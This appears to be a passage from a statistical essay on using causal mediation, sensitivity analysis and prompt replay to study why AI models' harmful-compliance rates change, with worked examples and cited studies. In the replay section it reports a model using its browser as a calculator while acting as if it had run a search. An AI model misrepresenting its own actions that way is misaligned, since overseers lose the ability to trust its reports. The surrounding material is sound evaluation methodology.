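Let $X$ be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and let $M$ be the mediator, here response length. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the response is labeled harmful and 0 otherwise. $M(x)$ is the length a response would have under model $x$, and $Y(x,m)$ is the label it would get if someone set the model to $x$ and the length to $m$.

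| Effect | Definition | Change in the harmful-label rate if the new model replaces the old one and... |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]$ | length changes with it |
| Controlled direct | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)]$ | every response has the same length $m$ |
| Natural direct | $\mathbb{E}[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))]$ | every response keeps the length it would have had under the old model |

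The *natural indirect effect* reverses the last of these. The old model stays, but every response gets the length it would have had under the new one:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))].$$

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the usual method of estimating a direct effect by adjusting for the mediator can be biased. They called their version the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used the same definition but called the effect "natural". According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the new name emphasises that the mediator still varies as it normally would, whereas a controlled effect fixes it at one value.

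Whether to use a controlled or natural direct effect depends on the decision being made. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the drug's controlled direct effects with and without it. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons. Similarly, a developer who plans to hold every response to a fixed length needs a controlled direct effect, while one who plans to restore the old model's writing habits, with some responses still longer than others, needs a natural direct effect.

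### The mediation formula and a worked example

If certain assumptions hold, the *mediation formula* gives the natural effects from ordinary averages:

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_m \big[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X{=}1, m) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X{=}0, m)\big]\Pr(m \mid X{=}0)$$

$$\text{NIE} = \sum_m \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X{=}0, m)\big[\Pr(m \mid X{=}1) - \Pr(m \mid X{=}0)\big]$$

The direct effect is the difference between the two models' harmful-label rates at each length, averaged according to how often the old model writes at that length. The indirect effect is how much the old model's overall harmful-label rate would change if it wrote at each length as often as the new model does, with its rate at each length held fixed. If the analyst has to adjust for other variables, such as the prompt, they calculate both effects separately at each value of those variables and then average the results.

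These invented figures produce the rise from 16% to 39%:

| | Share of responses that are long | Harmful labels among short responses | Harmful labels among long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| New model | 60% | 15% | 55% |

The old model's overall rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16, and the new model's is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.39. The effects are:

- **Total:** 0.39 − 0.16 = 0.23.
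- **Controlled direct:** 0.05 if every response is short, and 0.15 if every response is long.
- **Natural direct:** 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.
- **Natural indirect:** the share of long responses rises by 0.4, and a long response from the old model is 0.30 more likely to get a harmful label than a short one, so 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12.

The two natural effects add up to 0.19. The other 0.04 is an *interaction*, which arises because a long response raises the harmful-label rate by 0.40 in the new model, compared with 0.30 in the old one. Multiplying the extra 0.10 by the 0.4 rise in the share of long responses gives 0.04.

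Some definitions include the interaction in the indirect effect. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, calculates the natural indirect effect with the new model in place, which gives 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. The direct and indirect effects then add up to the total. Length accounts for 70% of the rise under this definition and 52% under Pearl's. Anyone reporting a "proportion mediated" therefore needs to state the definition used.

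The 0.16 figure is more useful to the developer than the 0.12 figure. Giving the new model the old model's response lengths would lower its harmful-label rate by 16 points, from 39% to 23%. The 0.12 figure is the effect of making the old model's responses longer, which nobody plans to do.

The interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the drug works. Similarly, an update might make responses longer and make the model add harmful detail only in long responses. With Pearl's definitions, both natural effects could then be zero even though harm had risen.

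### Four assumptions and how logs break them

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) states the four assumptions behind the mediation formula in symbols, where $C$ stands for the variables the analyst adjusts for and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Each can easily fail in a log:

| Assumption | In symbols | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
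| No unmeasured common cause of model and label | $Y(x,m) \perp X \mid C$ | The team gave the new model harder prompts, or changed the judge along with the model |
| No unmeasured common cause of length and label | $Y(x,m) \perp M \mid X, C$ | Requests for step-by-step guides lead to longer responses and more harmful detail |
| No unmeasured common cause of model and length | $M(x) \perp X \mid C$ | The old model ran with a cap of 512 tokens and the new one with 2,048 |
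| No common cause of length and label that the change of model affects | $Y(x,m) \perp M(x^*) \mid C$ | The new model complies more often, which changes both length and label |

Sending the same prompts to both models, with the same settings and judge, deals with the first and third assumptions. It doesn't secure the other two, because the team assigned the model but not the length. Robins and Greenland likewise point out that even a crossover trial, in which every patient receives both treatments, can't separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

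VanderWeele describes a misleading mediation analysis of a trial that randomly assigned patients to cognitive behavioural therapy. Those who received therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later, but they also took more antidepressants. When VanderWeele analysed antidepressants as a mediator in the traditional way, they appeared to make depression worse, probably because patients in more difficult situations were more likely to take them. The same problem could arise in a log if a model writes longer responses to the most dangerous requests because it adds warnings. Length could then seem to increase or reduce harm simply because of which requests received long responses.

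*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) shows how an estimate for text length can depend on what else the analysis includes. The study randomly assigned quiz takers to a human persuader or to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They followed Claude's suggestions 67.5% of the time and the humans' 59.9%. Claude wrote about 622 more words per quiz taker, and with word count as the only mediator, the indirect effect was 6.5 percentage points, most of the 7.6-point difference.

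The indirect effect through word count fell to 4.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to +10.9) once the model included four other text features. Only words of extreme emphasis, such as "completely", still had a clear indirect effect, of 1.4 points. Claude's longer messages also contained more of these words, so part of the effect first attributed to length may come from its confident wording. This is uncertain too, because the wording wasn't experimentally assigned either. An analyst of safety logs faces the same problem if an update changes tone, formatting and length together.

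A total effect near zero doesn't rule out mediation. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no clear total difference between the model and the human persuaders, but they estimated an indirect effect of +3.2 points through the five text features and a direct effect of −4.6 points. The human results came from the earlier study, so these estimates also depend on the first and third assumptions.

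The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that both models sometimes produce each length. If the old model never wrote a response longer than 500 tokens, the logs contain no data on how often its longer responses would be labeled harmful, so any estimate is an extrapolation.

### When the update changes how often the model complies

The fourth assumption is the most serious problem for length because it fails in the case developers care about. A new model that complies more often will usually write longer responses and have more of them labeled harmful, even if length has no effect on the labels.

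Suppose the old model begins to help in the opening of 20% of its responses, and the new model does so in 60%. A response is labeled harmful if and only if its opening begins to help. Of the responses that help, 90% are long, compared with 10% of refusals. The update has raised the harmful-label rate by 40 points, and length mediates none of that increase.

In the log, the share of long responses rises from 26% to 58%. The old model's harmful-label rate is 69% among long responses and 3% among short ones. The mediation formula therefore gives an indirect effect of about 0.32 × 0.67, or 21 points, but none of this effect is real. A developer who relied on it might shorten the model's responses and find that the model complied just as often.

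Adjusting for the opening in the usual way doesn't help, because the opening is both a confounder of length and label and a path by which the new model affects the label. Holding it fixed removes the effect under study. Under both models, every response that begins to help is labeled harmful and no response that begins to refuse is, so the direct and indirect effects would both come out as zero and the 40-point rise would disappear from the analysis.

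*Interventional effects* avoid this problem by changing the question. Instead of giving each response the length it would have had under the other model, they give it a length drawn at random from that model's responses. In the notation of *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data*, $G(x)$ is such a draw, and the effects are

$$\text{IDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,G(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0,G(0))], \qquad \text{IIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1,G(1))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1,G(0))].$$

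If $l$ is the direction of the opening and there is no other confounding, an analyst can calculate each term as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(x,G(x'))] = \sum_{l,m} \mathbb{E}(Y \mid x, l, m)\,\Pr(l \mid x)\,\Pr(m \mid x').$$

The openings follow model $x$, while the lengths follow model $x'$. In the example, the label depends only on the opening, so the formula gives 0.6 for the new model and 0.2 for the old one, regardless of length. This correctly gives an interventional direct effect of 40 percentage points and an indirect effect of zero.

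Interventional direct and indirect effects require weaker assumptions, but they also explain less. Drawing lengths at random breaks the link between a response's opening and its length. Suppose a response is harmful exactly when it is long and helps. If 60% of responses help, and those same responses are the long ones, then 60% are harmful. With random lengths, only 36% would be (0.6 × 0.6). The two effects therefore don't always add up to the total effect of the update.

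Interventional effects require someone to label the openings. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of health costs, uses these effects because disease severity probably affects both pain and spending. But its data don't include severity, and the paper notes that the method can't adjust for an unmeasured factor. A log without labelled openings has the same limitation. In either case, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong the missing factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

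Researchers have also long disputed whether natural effects are worth estimating. Naimi et al. (2014) review objections in epidemiology, including that these effects combine an outcome under one treatment with a mediator under another, and nobody can observe both for the same patient at the same time. The objection is a little weaker for language models, since a team can send one prompt to both models and then request responses of a chosen length. But requesting a length also changes the prompt, and separate attempts at the same prompt can begin differently.

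### Why comparing two regressions misleads

A common shortcut is to regress the outcome on the treatment, then add the mediator to the regression and see how much the treatment's coefficient shrinks. VanderWeele calls this the *difference method*. The closely related *product method*, which Baron and Kenny made popular, multiplies the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome.

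The difference method and the product method both work in simple conditions. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* gives an example with no confounding and no interaction, in which the total effect is 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793. Both methods correctly give an indirect effect of 0.1853, the difference method as 0.5646 − 0.3793 and the product method as 0.6036 × 0.3070.

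When there is an interaction, the estimates from a regression that omits it depend on the mix of records. In the earlier worked example, a linear regression without an interaction term, fitted to equal numbers of records from both models, would give a direct effect of 0.086 and an indirect effect of 0.144. These estimates don't match the effects under either Pearl's or VanderWeele's definitions.

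Logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no label, adds a further problem. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, and an odds ratio can change when an analyst adds a variable, even if that variable isn't a confounder or a mediator. In this example, half of each model's responses are long, so length can't mediate anything:

| | Harmful labels, short | Harmful labels, long | Harmful labels, all |
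|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| New model | 50% | 90% | 70% |

The new model raises the rate by 40 points at each length and overall. But the odds ratio is 9 within each length and 5.4 overall, so adding length to the regression increases the new model's coefficient from 1.69 to 2.20. The difference method therefore gives an indirect effect through length of −0.50, although the true value is zero.

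The same distortion can hide a real indirect effect. If the new model's share of long responses were 73.5% instead of 50%, its overall rate would be 79%. The coefficient would then be 2.20 with or without adjusting for length, so an analyst using the difference method would find no mediation. But about 9 points of the 49-point rise in the rate would have come through length.

According to VanderWeele, the problem disappears when the outcome is rare, and researchers often use 10% as the cutoff. Compliance is much more common than that in many safety logs, including Failure-First's model-by-model check. An analyst can still fit a logistic regression, preferably with an interaction between model and length. It is safer to use the regression to predict each model's compliance rate at each length, and put those rates into the mediation formula, than to compare coefficients.

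### An experiment that assigned length

The Korean study mentioned earlier for its detectors also shows how regression on length can fail, and what an experiment can do instead. Han trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write shorter, plainer Korean responses. The median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The training included no mention of investment advice, but when the model gave such advice afterwards, it included far fewer of the warnings that Korean industry rules require, for example that investors may lose their principal.

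The first test used 48 prompts with three runs each and did not limit the length of either model's responses. The stricter detector found required warnings in 27.6% of cases for the original model and 6.1% for the style-trained one. The looser detector found them in 36.4% and 14.0%. With both detectors, the share fell by about 22 percentage points.

The obvious explanation for the drop in warnings after style training is that shorter responses leave them out. To test this, Han first regressed warnings on which model wrote the response, controlling for the logarithm of response length. The coefficient for the model changed sign, which would mean that style training had increased warnings. Han rejected this result because style training itself changes response length, so controlling for length had over-corrected. The two models' response lengths also differed so much that the regression had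 few comparable responses, which probably made the problem worse.

Han then assigned the length instead, using the system prompt to ask for about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Han gave 192 prompts to the original model, the style-trained model and a third model that had learned to include the warnings. The token limit was high enough that it cut off no responses. Warnings often come at the end, so a hard cap would have removed them and created the effect being tested.

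The table shows the style-trained model's share of required warnings minus the original model's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Length requested | Looser detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (48 prompts) | −22.3 (−26.6 to −17.9) | −21.8 (−26.4 to −17.3) |
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to +0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.7) |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to +2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to +1.6) |
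| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

Most of the gap therefore disappears when both models receive the same length instruction. Han compares the models by requested length rather than actual length because actual length still depends on the model.

Length isn't the only thing that affects what share of the required warnings a model gives. At every requested length, the third model's share was 60 to 82 points higher than the original model's. When asked for 800 characters, the third model wrote a median of 620, compared with the original model's 1,062, so it can't have gained its advantage by writing more.

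Han concludes that length is sufficient to reproduce most of the gap, but not that length mediated the effect of style training. The two models behave similarly when told to write at the same length, but the experiment doesn't show why the style-trained model omitted warnings without that instruction. Training might have taught it to leave out caveats of all kinds, for example, and a request for 800 characters might prompt it to add them again. At 100 characters, both models' responses may also be too short to fit warnings, which would make the gap small however the training worked.

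The results are closest to controlled direct effects, one for each requested length. Subtracting them from the original 22-point gap leaves about 17 to 19 points at the two longer targets, or roughly 80% of the gap. VanderWeele calls this share the *proportion eliminated* and warns that it includes any interaction as well as mediation. The share is approximate because the two tests used different numbers of prompts. A natural direct effect would require the original model's usual lengths, but all four targets were shorter than the median of those lengths, which was about 1,480 characters in a test with a higher token limit.

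Another weakness of the study is that Han didn't record proof of which model answered each request in the warning tests, and so reports those results as unverified on this point. The design is still worth copying for harmful compliance. A team could prompt an old and a new model for responses of several lengths and compare the amount of harmful detail at each length. This comparison would be more useful than a regression on lengths that the prompts didn't specify.

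### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known regression on length in model evaluation predates this experiment. In AlpacaEval, a model judge chooses between responses from a tested model and a baseline model. Models could score higher by writing more, so in 2024 Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto published a length-controlled version. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the tested model, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the instruction. It then predicts how often the tested model would win if both responses were the same length.

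The result resembles a controlled direct effect, with the two responses held at equal length. This is a reasonable way to stop models from winning through length alone. But it assumes that the regression is accurate for responses of equal length, which may be rare for a very wordy model, and that no unmeasured factor affects both length and the judge's choice.

Han cites the method as earlier work on length bias but assigned length instead of adjusting for it. The reversed sign in the Korean study is a good reason for caution, though it came from a different regression and doesn't show that AlpacaEval's rankings are wrong. A similar correction would also be risky for harmfulness scores. If a model's long responses contain more usable harmful detail, removing the effect of length would remove part of the real harm from the score along with the judge's bias.

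### Reasoning volume as a mediator

A developer might find that further safety training made a model reason longer and comply less, and ask whether the extra reasoning was responsible.

The fourth assumption also fails here if the training changes the model's early leaning, because the opening could then reduce compliance even if the extra reasoning had no effect. Estimating an interventional effect would require labels for the openings of the stored traces, which is impossible if the provider hides the reasoning text.

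Mediation analysis can't split the effect of switching reasoning on in this way, because every record with reasoning off has zero reasoning tokens, so the two conditions don't overlap in reasoning length. Comparing two versions of a reasoning model, or two system prompts, is more promising because both conditions can produce short and long traces.

A better test would follow Han's design by giving both versions the same set of reasoning limits, then comparing the versions at each assigned limit. The earlier cautions about reasoning limits still apply.

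Token counts may also be a poor measure of the part of reasoning that matters. VanderWeele explains that random errors in measuring a mediator usually make the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. If recognising the harm stops a model from complying, the number of tokens only roughly measures that recognition. A small indirect effect through token count would then be weak evidence that reasoning didn't matter.

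### Mediation inside the network

Researchers also use the term "mediation analysis" for experiments on a model's internal components, which answer a different question. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, ran six small Qwen and Llama models on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a few keywords. They replaced one component's activations in the harmful run with those from the harmless run and measured how far the next token's probabilities moved toward those of the harmless run. The largest positive effects came from late layers, mainly from the blocks that transform each token's representation rather than those that pass information between tokens. They could set this mediator directly, whereas the lengths in a stored log are already fixed. But the outcome was the next token's probabilities, not a harmful label on a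 complete response, and the change could partly reflect the different keywords. Such an experiment can help locate where a model processes a harmful request, but it can't show how much of a rise in harmful labels came from longer responses.

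## Replays, experiments and sensitivity analysis

An analyst can't hold a confounder fixed if the log doesn't contain it. Many logs leave out the system prompt, the provider's load or the exact version of the model. With *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst uses the existing log to work out how strong such a variable would have to be to explain a result. Testing whether it does requires new data from an experiment or a *replay*, which means running stored prompts again on the same model or another one.

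### The strength a hidden confounder would need

Failure-First proposes a cutoff of 661 tokens for flagging a response. On its own records, this cutoff catches 62.9% of the 798 compliances and wrongly flags 37.3% of the 953 refusals. About 59% of the responses above the cutoff are therefore compliances, compared with 33% of those below. The ratio of these two rates, called the *risk ratio*, is about 1.77.

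Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden variable $U$ by two numbers. In this case, $\text{RR}_{EU}$ is how many times more common a value of $U$ is among long responses than among short ones, taking the value with the largest ratio. $\text{RR}_{UD}$ is the largest ratio between the compliance rates at two values of $U$, among responses in the same length group. They prove that if long and short responses had the same mix of $U$, the risk ratio would still be at least

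$$\text{RR}_{\text{observed}} \Big/ \frac{\text{RR}_{EU} \times \text{RR}_{UD}}{\text{RR}_{EU} + \text{RR}_{UD} - 1}.$$

The proof holds for one or more hidden variables of any kind. It also doesn't require length to cause compliance, so the method can be used for possible indicators as well as possible causes.

The *E-value* is how large both numbers would have to be, if they were equal, to bring the risk ratio down to 1:

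$$\text{E-value} = \text{RR} + \sqrt{\text{RR}(\text{RR}-1)} = 1.77 + \sqrt{1.77 \times 0.77} \approx 2.9.$$

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that analysts also report the E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. Here the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.59 to 1.97, and the lower limit has an E-value of 2.55. That value is a little too high, because the interval treats every record as independent and Failure-First chose the cutoff that best separated these same records.

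Logistic regression gives an odds ratio, here 2.85, instead of a risk ratio. Using it directly in the formula would give an E-value of 5.1. For outcomes as common as this one, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* takes the square root of the odds ratio first, which gives an E-value of 2.8.

Model identity could be strong enough to pass this test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 313 harmful prompts to five small models. With one answer per prompt, the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.3% to 16.6%, a 55-fold difference. But among the twelve models compared earlier, compliance rates range from 32% to 63%, a ratio of about 2. A variable with that ratio would need an $\text{RR}_{EU}$ of about 8 to explain the length signal. One very wordy model could reach that value. Just under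 half of all responses exceed 661 tokens, so a model that exceeds this cutoff 90% of the time is about nine times as common among long responses as among short ones.

Passing the test shows only that a variable could explain the result. The length signal was at least as strong within individual models as in the pooled data, so model identity evidently doesn't explain it. The E-value is more useful for variables missing from the log, since an analyst can adjust for recorded ones directly.

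The prompt is a more serious potential confounder. If a model always refuses some prompts, $\text{RR}_{UD}$ has no upper limit, and an $\text{RR}_{EU}$ of 1.77 could be enough to explain away the association. This is the older Cornfield condition, from the debate over smoking and lung cancer. An E-value of 2.9 therefore understates the risk of confounding by prompts, because it is calculated for two equally strong associations.

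### Explained variance and bounds

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer a similar measure for linear regression. Their *robustness value* is the share of the remaining variation in both variables that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, gives the formula as

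$$\text{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f^2 = \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

The correlation between exceeding 661 tokens and complying is about 0.26, so $R^2$ is 0.065 and the robustness value is 0.23. To account for the whole correlation, a confounder that explained equal shares of the variation in compliance and in whether responses exceed 661 tokens would have to explain 23% of each. If it explained all the remaining variation in compliance, explaining 6.5% of the variation in whether responses exceed 661 tokens would be enough.

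These figures are easier to judge when compared with a logged variable. Differences between the nine provider rows in the length report explain about 5% of the variation in compliance. A hidden variable with an equally weak link to compliance would have to explain nearly 60% of the variation in length group. But prompts probably explain much more of the variation in compliance than providers do, so a hidden variable could also explain more than 5%. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that robustness measures usually still require a judgement about how large a bias is plausible.

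The calculation changes when all the records in a group share the same exposure, for example when an analyst compares reasoning models with other models. A confounder can then explain only differences between groups. Strezhnev reanalysed a study of sea-level rise and attitudes to climate policy in which only 32% of the remaining variation in attitudes was between counties. Correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

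An analyst can also calculate bounds without guessing how strong the confounder is. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives a version by Sjölander that uses only the observed rates and group sizes. For the 661-token cutoff, the adjusted risk ratio could be from 0.44 to 4.7. Such bounds always include 1, so they can't establish an association. If the analyst assumes that neither of Ding and VanderWeele's two numbers exceeds 2, the range narrows to 1.33 to 2.36, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

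### Negative controls

A *negative control* repeats the analysis with a variable that can't have the relationship in question, so any association must come from bias or chance. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires that the control have no causal link to the other variable in the comparison and that it share the sources of bias of the variable it replaces.

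The length of a model's answers to harmless prompts can serve as a control when analyzing a safety log. For each harmful prompt, the analyst replaces the response's length with the length of the same model's answer to a fixed harmless question, such as how photosynthesis works. This length reflects how much the model usually writes but can't depend on whether it complied with the harmful request.

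In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, model A wrote about 1,000 tokens and model B about 300, whether they complied or refused. If their answers about photosynthesis were the same lengths, the control would have an AUROC of 0.90, the same as the real lengths. This would show that the models' writing habits could produce the whole signal. A control with an AUROC near 0.5 would point to some other explanation.

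For latency, a team can send a short fixed request just before each harmful prompt. If these requests also take longer before compliances than before refusals, the state of the service probably explains part of the latency difference.

Neither control shares the harmful prompt, so neither can detect confounding by the prompt. *Negative controls* also warns that selection or measurement error can make a control show an association, and that opposing biases can cancel out and leave no association. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result. For the harmless-length control, that might be an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

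### Combining a log, an experiment and a replay

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how to compare models when users choose which one to use. The paper is about the quality of responses, such as summaries and code, rather than safety. Their causal graph has five variables: the observed context $X$, the user's hidden state $U$, the chosen model $A$, the response $M$ and the outcome $Y$. The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the outcome. The model affects the outcome only through its response.

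They combine three sources of data: a large confounded log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay that runs any model on stored contexts. The method needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance decides which model each user in the experiment gets | Users can switch to another model |
| Valid replay | The replay produces the same distribution of responses as the real service, and only kinds of response that the experiment also scored | The replay lacks the original system prompt |
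| Consistent outcomes | The same response, context and hidden state lead to the same distribution of outcomes in every source | The scoring rules change after the log ends |
| No hidden cause of the response | Once context and model are fixed, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the response | The model remembers earlier chats that the log leaves out |
| Matching contexts | The experiment's contexts have the same distribution as the contexts of interest | The experiment covers only easy tasks |

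Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment for response $m$ in context $x$. The main theorem is that the average outcome if everyone with context $x$ used model $a$ is

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\left[r^*(x,M)\right],$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of responses in the replay.

The proof starts with random assignment, which makes the model independent of the user's hidden state. The response is also independent of that state, because the state doesn't affect it once the context and model are fixed. The users who received any given response in the experiment are therefore a representative mix, and their average score is unbiased. Because outcomes are consistent, the same score applies if someone sets the model. The replay shows how often the model would write each response, and weighting the scores by those frequencies gives the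 result. The last assumption is needed only to average over contexts.

In an invented example, half the users are strict and half are lenient, and every response is either detailed or brief. Strict users approve 50% of detailed responses and 30% of brief ones, while lenient users approve 90% and 70%. A randomised experiment would therefore find approval rates of 70% for detailed responses and 50% for brief ones. In the replay, model A writes detailed responses 80% of the time and model B 40%, so their true approval rates are 66% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 58% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5).

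Now suppose that 90% of strict users choose model A and 90% of lenient users choose model B. Approval in the log is then 50% for model A and 74% for model B, which reverses the order. Comparing responses of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, because strict users are more likely to have received detailed responses. In the log, detailed responses have 65% approval and brief ones 58%, so the gap is 7 points instead of 20.

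The log is therefore unnecessary for identification, but it can still reduce random error when the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of using it. For each method, they measure *regret*, the average loss from using the model it recommends instead of the best one. The table gives results for summarising news articles, across 48 combinations of sample size, confounding and scoring rule:

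| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools it with the experiment, using a weight chosen on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses nothing else to learn the scores | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Starts from its predictions and corrects them with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from its predictions, then pools both sources to correct what remains | 4.40 | 24.0% |
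| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of responses, then scores it with the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The confounded log did surprisingly well on its own. Recommending a model only requires ranking the models correctly, and the bias in this benchmark often seems to have left the best ones at the top. A correct ranking wouldn't be enough for a safety team that needs an accurate compliance rate.

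More experimental data made the log less useful. With a log of 2,000 records and 20 experimental records, EXP-Only, which ignores the log, had a regret of 0.0170, and CVCI had a regret of 0.0128. With 200 experimental records, EXP-Only's regret fell to 0.0121, while CVCI's stayed at 0.0128. These differences are small compared with the noise. The size of the log should not affect EXP-Only, yet its regret with 20 experimental records was 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log.

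The ranking also depended on how the outcome was scored. In a coding benchmark, Representation-EXP had slightly lower regret than the better of OBS-Only and CVCI when the score ignored whether a patch fixed the problem, but 0.0415 higher regret when fixing the problem had its full weight. Both benchmarks used real tasks and responses, but Jin and Syrgkanis constructed the confounded choices and the random assignment, so the results don't show which method would work best on a real log.

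### What carries over to safety labels

Analyses of safety logs should separate generating a response from scoring it, because the safety label usually comes from a judge rather than from the user who chose the model. If one judge labels every replayed response with the same rubric, without seeing the model or campaign, no hidden user state can affect the label. Replaying the stored prompts and labelling the new responses is then enough to compare the models' labelled compliance rates on those prompts.

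This doesn't correct a biased judge, so the replay still needs the hand-labelled sample described earlier.

The theorem concerns a model's average outcome, not whether length indicates compliance. But replaying each prompt several times also produces a length and a label for every attempt. This can add attempts to cells that had only one in the log, so that the within-cell methods described earlier apply.

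Replay helps less with the other two correlates, reasoning volume and latency. The model generates a new opening in each replay, so an early leaning toward one answer can still affect both how much it reasons and what it answers. Latency also depends on the provider's load at the time of the original run, which a replay can't reproduce.

### When a replay fails

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next response, and used these responses to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release.

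When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But replay's rate predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many rates barely moved. The largest error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

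Williams and colleagues traced such errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The prompts can't explain a difference between the replayed and real rates in this test, so any difference must come from the replay environment. This accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the mismatch came mainly from a different sampling pipeline, which they have since fixed.

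Before replaying stored prompts on other models, a safety team can run the same check by sending a few hundred of them to the original endpoint and comparing the lengths and labels of the responses with those in the log. A clear difference could mean that the log lacks a system prompt or setting, or that the endpoint has changed since the log was recorded. The prompts should include some on which the model usually complied, because a replay that produced only refusals would look accurate on prompts the model always refused.

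Conversations with several turns are harder to replay. The stored history contains the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them, so a new model has to continue a conversation it might have taken in another direction. Williams and colleagues replayed only one response per conversation, and preliminary tests with more turns didn't clearly improve their predictions. They studied ordinary ChatGPT use, so this result may not hold for adversarial conversations in which each request builds on the previous answer.

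Tool calls are also hard to replay because a web page or file may have changed since the original call. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When a detector was given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access raised this to 49.5%, close to chance.

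### An experiment for length, latency and reasoning

A new experiment avoids these problems by recording everything from the start. The team sends every model the same prompts, several times each, in random order over several days, so date and load have no systematic link to the prompt or model. The team also stores the full input, keeps the token cap high and hides the model and condition from the judge.

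| Question | What the team assigns | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does length separate compliances from refusals? | The same prompts for every model, with no length request | AUROC within cells |
| Does latency add anything to the token counts? | A random provider and sending time | AUROC within cells, using the time that the token counts don't explain |
| Does asking for a different length change compliance? | A random length request, or none | Compliance rates by request |
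| Does a reasoning limit change compliance? | A random limit | Compliance rates by limit |

Choosing the provider at random also makes it possible to test whether the provider affects compliance. If a model complies more often through one provider than another on the same prompts, the difference must be due to the providers or to chance.

When a prompt requests a particular length, each response needs two labels, one for whether the model helped and one for how much harmful detail it gave. A request for fifty words might reduce the detail without making the model refuse more often. With only one label, a judge could count a short answer that complied as a refusal, and the length request would seem to have caused more refusals. The earlier Korean experiment on investment warnings is a good example to follow here.

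The reasoning part should include only models that respond to the limit. A short pilot on harmless prompts can check this.

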